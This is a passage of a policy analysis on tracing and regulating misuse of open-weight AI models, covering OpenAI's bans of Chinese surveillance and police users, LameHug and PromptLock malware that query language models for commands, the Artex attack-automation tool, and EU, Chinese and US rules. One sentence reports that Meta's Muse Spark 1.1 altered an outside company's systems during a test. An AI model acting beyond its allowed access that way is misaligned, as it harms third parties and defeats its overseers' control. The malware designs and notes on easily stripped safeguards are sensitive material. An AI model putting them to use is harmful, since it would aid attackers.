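OpenAI saw no evidence that the product ran on its own models. But one account asked ChatGPT to debug and modify code for it, which most often referred to llama3.1:8b, the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, running on Ollama. OpenAI's logs for its closed model therefore revealed the probable use of an open one, for which Meta had no comparable logs.

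The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and kept mainland Chinese office hours, so OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China, but it did not name a company or agency. It could not see whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code, and it could not verify the sales pitches, whose writers had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Nover wrote in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* that the program was built on Llama, but OpenAI had found only that Llama's name appeared in code someone was still fixing.

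OpenAI suggested that the operators of any open models involved could help assess the impact. A hosting company could do so if it had run Llama for the group. But the group may have run the model itself, since Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 4 GB at four bits per weight and fits on an ordinary laptop.

The group could easily have avoided exposure by debugging with a Qwen or DeepSeek model on its own machines, where OpenAI would have seen nothing. Other code that the same account worked on referred to those models. Open models have become much better at programming since then, so similar groups now have less need of ChatGPT.

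### Status reports from a police operation

A year later, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user it linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the user having ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", campaigns to harass and silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images. The reports also mentioned using AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write content.

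OpenAI could check some of the user's claims. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report included an unusual hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot in posts from late October onwards.

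The hashtag is good evidence that the user knew about a real operation. It isn't evidence of which model, if any, wrote the posts, and OpenAI could not confirm the claim about DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI's summary lists locally deployed models among the operation's apparent resources. That sounds firmer than the evidence, which is one user's unverified reports.

Cheung and Lau's review of Chinese tenders also found police pilot projects, so some Chinese police forces have probably at least tried open models. There is much less evidence that they rely on them.

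Some of the operations aimed to get critics removed from social media. The user described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm whether or how anyone had sent the complaints. The user also suggested that some false complaints came with AI-generated screenshots, but OpenAI does not name the model that made them.

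A model that filters posts automatically would be even harder to identify from outside. Tests that query a model need words or probabilities to compare, but outsiders who submitted test posts to a filter would see only which ones were removed. A list of banned words or a human censor might also have removed them. A procurement tender, a leaked file or an insider is more likely to reveal the model.

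OpenAI's cases are also a poor guide to how many police forces use open models, in China or elsewhere, because the company learns only about people who use ChatGPT for part of their work. A force that used only local models would not appear in its reports.

### LameHug and a hosted Qwen model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails from hijacked accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the senders posed as ministry officials and emailed government authorities three variants of malware. CERT-UA published its findings a week later in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025).

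Malware usually contains the commands it will run, but the malware LameHug obtained commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public database of attack methods, records that LameHug sent requests to the model through Hugging Face's API. LameHug then ran the commands it received, which gathered documents and information about the infected computer.

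Anyone with a copy of LameHug could therefore find out which model it used and what instructions it sent. The model's name is stronger evidence here than on a product's label or in a settings file, because a hosting service needs the name to route a request to the right model.

The hosted design also created records outside the victim's network. A host can look up the account behind a request and block its access key, which would cut the malware off from its source of commands. Even if the account had a false name or the key belonged to someone else, investigators would have somewhere to start. Victims could notice the traffic too. Splunk's *Analytics Story* describes requests to this model as abnormal on most company networks.

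CERT-UA attributed LameHug with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state-sponsored hacking group. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that the agency had not explained why. MITRE's list of groups that use LameHug names APT28 without giving a confidence level.

The model probably made little difference to the attack, since malware has collected documents and system information with fixed commands for decades. Commands that change each time might get past some security software, but the calls to Hugging Face gave defenders something new to look for. Securitricks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025), only a brief summary on a security website, says the attack looked like a proof of concept, which is consistent with the model adding little.

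### PromptLock and a local gpt-oss model

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment. PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, so it needed no hosting company. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files, but knew of no victims.

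Like LameHug, the PromptLock samples contained the model's name and the instructions for it, but they gave no indication of who had written the malware or why. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype, built for a study and uploaded during testing. ESET had identified the model correctly, but without the researchers' statement, outsiders could easily have mistaken an academic experiment for an early version of criminal malware.

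If criminals used the same design, no hosting company would receive the prompts or have an account to block. A platform's last record would be the download of gpt-oss-20b, which might have happened months earlier and would look like any other download.

Investigators could still examine a captured copy of the malware, as ESET did, or the machine that ran the model. Many office computers lack the memory that gpt-oss-20b needs, so an attacker might well run the model on another machine, and the victim's network might then record connections to it. If the attacker rented that machine, investigators could trace it to a cloud company's customer records.

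### The British warning and Artex

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The warning concerns attackers who misuse software that security teams developed to test their own defences. The attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Resellers can offer access to closed models, so the rise does not measure how many attackers use open ones.

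The NCSC named Artex as the program receiving the most attention. Artex directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in but has no model of its own. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) reports that users connect a model of their choice from Anthropic, DeepSeek or another developer. Artex's author removed the public code in October, but others already had copies and were distributing them, much as people do with model weights.

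*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an FBI analysis of the models that attackers had connected to Artex installations they controlled. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated, which the FBI attributed to their capabilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards. The security company Censys had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, and the FBI expected the true number of installations to be much higher. Installations that investigators can reach probably overrepresent careless attackers, as the scan for Ollama machines did.

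Knowing that an attacker used DeepSeek Flash doesn't reveal where the model ran. It might have run on a private machine, at a hosting company or on DeepSeek's own service. Even if a company ran the model, its account records could point to the wrong person. Amazon found that some groups with links to China were stealing access keys for AI models and using them to pay for further thefts, so the accounts would be in the victims' names.

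*China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) covers the most prominent Artex case. It reports that American officials believe hackers tied to China were most likely responsible for breaches of systems used by the two agencies, but it doesn't name a model. The FBI's wider analysis makes DeepSeek a reasonable guess, though other attackers' habits are weak evidence about a particular break-in.

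Finding Artex on a network doesn't identify the operator either, because both criminals and state-backed groups use it. Security companies have traditionally recognised groups by their tools, but this is getting harder because hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, according to analysts who spoke to Johnson (2026) for *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

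### Whether the model made a difference

| Case | Which model? | Who operated it? | Did the model make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer Review | Code named Llama 3.1 8B; use unconfirmed | Unnamed people, probably in China | Unknown |
| Police "cyber special operations" | User claimed trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | Chinese law enforcement, on the available evidence | Unknown |
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, named in its requests | APT28, with medium confidence | Probably very little |
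| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b, named in the samples | New York University researchers, by their own account | No known attack |
| Artex installations analysed by the FBI | Mostly DeepSeek Flash | Criminals and state-backed groups | Faster attacks; the contribution of open weights is unclear |
| Breaches of CIA and FBI systems | Not named | Probably hackers tied to China | Officials think AI helped them break in repeatedly |

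The best evidence that AI helped attackers concerns speed and skill. The FBI found that some Artex attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Its notice, which the local news site JC Post reprinted as *FBI warning* (2026), also links Artex to the theft of some 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

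The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. This matches the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would make attackers quicker and more efficient without changing their goals.

These comparisons are between attacks with AI and attacks without it. To measure what open weights contributed, investigators would have to compare an open model with whatever the attacker would otherwise have used. Artex also works with closed models, so someone without DeepSeek could have used stolen access to Claude or GPT. Lawfare cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, but was worse at finding and exploiting weaknesses.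 Many attackers may therefore choose open models because they are cheap and rarely refuse. Loui made a similar point about the older DeepSeek models that some groups use, calling their safeguards "easy to overcome".

In propaganda and harassment, the choice of model may matter even less. The Chinese police user recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. In a separate Russian operation, someone generated seven tweets from a single ChatGPT prompt, and different accounts posted six of them. The most popular tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded from this that audience size probably mattered more than the use of AI. The same would presumably apply to posts written with Qwen.

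Investigators could directly test how much open weights contributed to a break-in. With a captured Artex installation, they could repeat the attacker's task on an isolated copy of the target, first with DeepSeek, then with a closed model, then with conventional tools. If both models succeeded, investigators could compare the cost of each run and the number of refusals to see what the attacker had gained by choosing the open one.

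## What governments can require, and of whom

Governments can order people to keep records and hand them over, so they don't have to wait for leaks or careless mistakes in settings files. But a government has to address its order to someone. For an open-weight model, that could be the developer before release, the platform that shares the file, the company that runs the model for customers, the people who alter it, or the final user.

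### Duties on developers in the European Union

A government has its best chance to require tests, marks or a licence before release, when the developer normally has the only copies of the weights. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires fairly little of most open-weight developers at that stage.

The Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. For Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives

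6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³

so even a model that fits on a laptop can count.

Developers of such models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence is free and open-source and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Under the guidelines, a licence does not count as free if it bans commercial use or makes users above a certain size get separate permission. Llama's licence probably does not qualify, because it makes companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask Meta for a licence. Kimi K3's probably does not qualify either, because of its revenue limit for hosting companies.

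The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An open-weight developer can test its model before release as well as any other developer, but it receives no usage data afterwards, so it will learn of most incidents from news reports.

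The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (whichever is higher), and order it to withdraw the model. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but gpt-oss came out three days after that cutoff and does not get the extra time. A withdrawal order could remove a model from the developer's own download page but not from other people's machines. None of these duties requires the developer to find out who downloads a model.

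### China's draft rules for releases

China has proposed controlling the release itself. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register certain transfers since that day, while the ministries work on the final rules.

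The draft sets limits for large models, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists these limits as more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion weights, or capabilities among the world's top ten. A model trained on what China classes as "important data" would face restrictions at any size, and one trained on "core data" could not leave the country. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the size limit, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, so the limit would affect K3's successors rather than K3 itself.

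For now, the burden on open releases looks light. A ministry spokesperson told reporters that open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as a company files (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration within a week, according to the CCTV-linked account. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

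Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness against control. He doubts that fear of dissidents would trigger a clampdown, because China already monitors online speech closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on overseas access.

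Through registration, the Chinese government learns which company is about to release which model, but not who will download the weights, and it can refuse the release.

### Why American export rules stop at publication

In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict them for now, but to collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act. US export rules have not restricted published weights either. They exempt software that is already widely disseminated, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

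In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of certain powerful closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the rule excluded them because nobody can contain a model once it has spread around the world. The government never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, and formally did so in November 2026.

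The exemption from export rules could discourage developers from checking who downloads their models. The consultancy inno3 describes it as covering models that anyone can get without prior access control. If that is right, a developer that starts asking downloaders for passports could lose the exemption for its model.

Pressure for restrictions grew in July 2026, when the White House accused Moonshot of building K3 with answers from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and "Entity List designations" were options, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what American companies could supply to it, but would not in itself stop them from downloading Kimi's weights.

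Sanctions could go further by banning dealings with the company, but the law behind most American sanctions protects "informational materials", and weights might qualify. They might also count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since people can't read them and nobody wrote them by hand. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but argues that any licensing system should have free-speech protections.

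Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed Nvidia's letter against broad restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter says that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier, but concedes that developers lose control of weights after release. Just Security adds that ending open releases in America would probably push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models. This is a good argument against stopping American releases, but not against testing models before release.

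The US government's voluntary safety review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that this is a mistake, because publishing a model doesn't make it safer. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2.

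Critics reply that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can get around the safeguards on closed models too. This understates the difference, because the provider of a closed model can shut accounts or withdraw the model. Testing before release still makes sense if the testers remove the safeguards themselves, because they then learn what users will be able to do with the weights while the developer can still decide not to release them.

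### Identity checks and staged release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of release based on a risk assessment, instead of a simple choice between open and closed models. For example, a developer might first offer a model through its own service, then give the weights to a few vetted organisations, and only then decide whether to publish them.

Tracing works best at the middle stage, because the developer can mark each recipient's copy differently. But a mark can't bring back a leaked file, and vetting didn't prevent the LLaMA leak.

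Identity checks achieve much less on a public download page. Like today's access forms, they would record only the first recipient. They would also be a big change, because few downloads now require even a form. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users, which would destroy the core of open access and still do little to prevent domestic misuse.

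Privacy is another objection, because a register of verified downloaders would include reporters, hospitals and dissidents, and a government could demand a copy. Most honest users would give their real names, but someone planning a crime could have another person download the model. The case for checking identities is therefore strongest for a few very capable models that only a small number of organisations have received.

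### Sharing platforms

A platform knows which files it offers and can take them down. The technology reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, because others would download the weights abroad. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. A ban would push dangerous models onto the kinds of sites that sell stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies don't use.

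The evidence partly supports both. Meta's takedown notices removed hundreds of copies of LLaMA from GitHub, but the model kept spreading. Most people, however, take the most convenient copy, and three uploaders produced about half of the compressed copies of uncensored models on Hugging Face. Removing their pages would inconvenience many casual users but would hardly hinder a determined criminal.

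Removing models also hinders tracing. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* argues that broader controls may make it harder to see where models go. If Hugging Face had to delete every Qwen model, people would get them from foreign sites or BitTorrent, and Hugging Face could no longer log which accounts downloaded them.

Governments could impose a narrower duty on platforms to keep those download logs for a fixed time, compare new uploads with known base models, and require uploaders to state which models theirs derive from. Governments could then order the removal of specific models that had failed a safety test. MacCarthy acknowledges that sites outside American jurisdiction would remain a problem, and proposes cooperation with China. The two countries set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI in September 2026.

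### Hosting companies and the June 2026 order

Companies that host models have access to their users' accounts, payments and prompts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. But a US order about two closed models showed that even a host can find it hard to identify its users.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later loosened the restriction on Mythos and then unblocked both models, according to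 CEPA, a think tank.

The order covered people who were neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere. A host typically knows a customer's name, email address, payment card and IP address, none of which establishes citizenship. Judging nationality by IP address would misclassify both an American on holiday in Paris and a French tourist in Boston. A company may also share one account among employees of many nationalities.

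The episode shows that a leading provider didn't have the information this rule required. It doesn't prove that hosts can't identify their users, because Anthropic could presumably have checked passports given months to prepare.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released", and Harvard Law Review argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights. The Commerce Department might reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. But the same regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a release, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code.

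China's draft takes the opposite approach. Its commerce ministry said installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but offering it through an API, an app or a website would not, according to 第一财经's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026). This rule is much easier to follow, since a company knows when it hands over weights but often doesn't know a user's nationality.

A newer American rule also requires data centres to check who owns and controls their customers, which they can more realistically find out. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo,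 including China. Ownership can be hidden behind shell companies, but it usually leaves corporate records, and there are far fewer large customers than individual users.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but otherwise doesn't depend on which model the customer trains or runs. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is a plausible chokepoint for a model as large as K3, but not for gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a good laptop.

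Governments could also make hosts responsible for the models they serve, and Americans have discussed liability for hosting Chinese ones. A host knows the name of each model it runs, but the rule would also have to define a Chinese model. Composer 2 has Chinese base weights and, by Cursor's account, about three times as much American training as Chinese. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has Meta's weights, trained further on a Chinese model's answers. To classify such models, a host would need reliable records of their lineage, and its customers would have a new reason to falsify those records.

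Monitoring duties also raise a privacy problem. To learn what customers use a model for, a host has to read at least some of their prompts, including those of people who chose an open model to avoid being read. If the duty is too intrusive, customers with small models will move them to their own machines, where nobody keeps records for investigators. A duty to identify large customers and investigate specific complaints would drive fewer customers away.

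### People who alter models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. If they don't know how much computation the original training took, they use a third of the relevant compute threshold instead. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

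For Llama 3.1 8B, a third comes to about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Suppose the firm in the invented example fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of old case files. By the same estimate, that takes

6 × 8 billion × 100 million ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸

which is about one fifty-thousandth of the limit. Nearly all ordinary fine-tuning is far below it, and so is removing a model's safeguards, which can take minutes. The limit measures effort, and a small effort can make a model much more dangerous.

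If Composer 2's own training took three times as much computation as its base model's, it used nine times the limit. Anysphere would then have to document its changes for European regulators, which would be hard without naming the base model, Kimi. Regulators could therefore learn from a company's paperwork which base model it used, even if the public could not.

The threshold is hard to check because comparing weights can show that one model derives from another, but can't reliably show how much computation the derivation took. A regulator would need training logs or cloud invoices. To get them, it would first have to know whom to ask, and many people who alter models on Hugging Face use pseudonyms.

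The Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, even if the system is open-source. This requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, though the Commission proposed in November 2025 that systems already on the market have until February 2027. The duty falls on whoever provides the finished system, such as the firm that sells the letter-writing product. That firm controls the software that draws each token, so it can add a watermark there and doesn't need one that survives in the weights.

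Such a mark only has to show that a machine produced the text. An applicant who found one in a rejection letter would learn that AI had written the letter, but not which model was used, who ran it, or whether the same system had ranked the application.

### The final user

The user's own records show most clearly what a system is actually used for, and the AI Act requires users to keep such records for some uses. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping public authorities examine applications for residence permits, so it would cover the agency's product. The firm would have to document how it built the system, including any pre-trained model from another company. The agency would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell applicants that it used the system, and register that use.

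These duties would answer all three questions about the invented product without fingerprinting. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The part of the register that covers migration is also closed to the public, so a regulator could look the agency up, but a journalist would still need a source or a document.

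Self-reporting works for organisations that intend to obey the law, but fraudsters won't register. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so registration would have revealed nothing about the Llama products sold to Western armed forces, let alone ChatBIT.

### Whether liability can follow a lineage

A weight comparison can establish with almost no doubt that a harmful model descends from Llama, but that alone doesn't mean Meta should pay for the harm. A court would normally also ask what made the model harmful, whether the defendant was responsible for that, and whether the harm was foreseeable.

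Suppose an uploader removes a model's refusals, a repackager quantizes the result and a fraudster uses the copy. An expert could test every version with the same requests. If the original refuses them and the first derivative complies, the uploader introduced the problem. The test only works if someone has kept each version, and it identifies a file, not the person behind the account that uploaded it. With a merged model, the harmful behaviour may come from one parent model or only from the combination.

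The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product and sells it can be liable for defects, and someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer. Liability therefore falls mainly on businesses that sell something, and the base model's developer isn't automatically liable.

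The directive's introduction treats software as commercial if it is offered in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security or compatibility. A download form like Meta's, which collects names and dates of birth, might therefore weaken a developer's claim to the exemption.

The directive would not help the applicant much either. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not a wrongly refused residence permit. The applicant would have to challenge the decision under administrative or data-protection law, in a claim against the agency, which is already known.

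Lawmakers could instead make base developers strictly liable for any harm caused by models derived from theirs. Fingerprints would make that rule fairly easy to apply whenever a court could obtain the suspect model's weights. But the rule would punish developers for acts they can't see or prevent, and many would probably stop publishing weights. Liability for skipping tests or ignoring known dangers before release is easier to defend, because the developer controlled those things. Under that rule, investigators would use a model's lineage mainly to learn whose records to request.

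### What deterrence needs besides attribution

A penalty deters a company only if the expected cost of breaking the rule exceeds the gain:

chance of punishment × penalty > gain

If a firm saves €600,000 by ignoring its duties and the fine is €15 million, the chance of punishment has to be above 4%. That chance is a product of several others. Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of noticing the breach, and then a 50% chance each of identifying the firm, proving the case and collecting the fine:

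0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 3.8%

The firm would do slightly better by breaking the rule. A perfect fingerprint might make proof certain and double the overall figure to 7.5%, which would be enough to make compliance the better choice. But if the firm is in a country that won't enforce the fine, the last factor is close to zero and better fingerprints would make little difference. Inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and agreements between countries would raise the factors that fingerprints don't affect.

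Armies and state-backed hackers don't expect to pay fines. Governments can threaten them with sanctions, criminal charges or retaliation, but all of these require knowing fairly confidently who was responsible. Ukraine attributed LameHug to APT28 with only medium confidence, although the malware contained the model's name. The name of a model that anyone can download hardly narrows the list of suspects. If a government sanctioned DeepSeek because a hacker had run its weights, it might punish a company that knew nothing about the attack, and the hacker would still have the weights.
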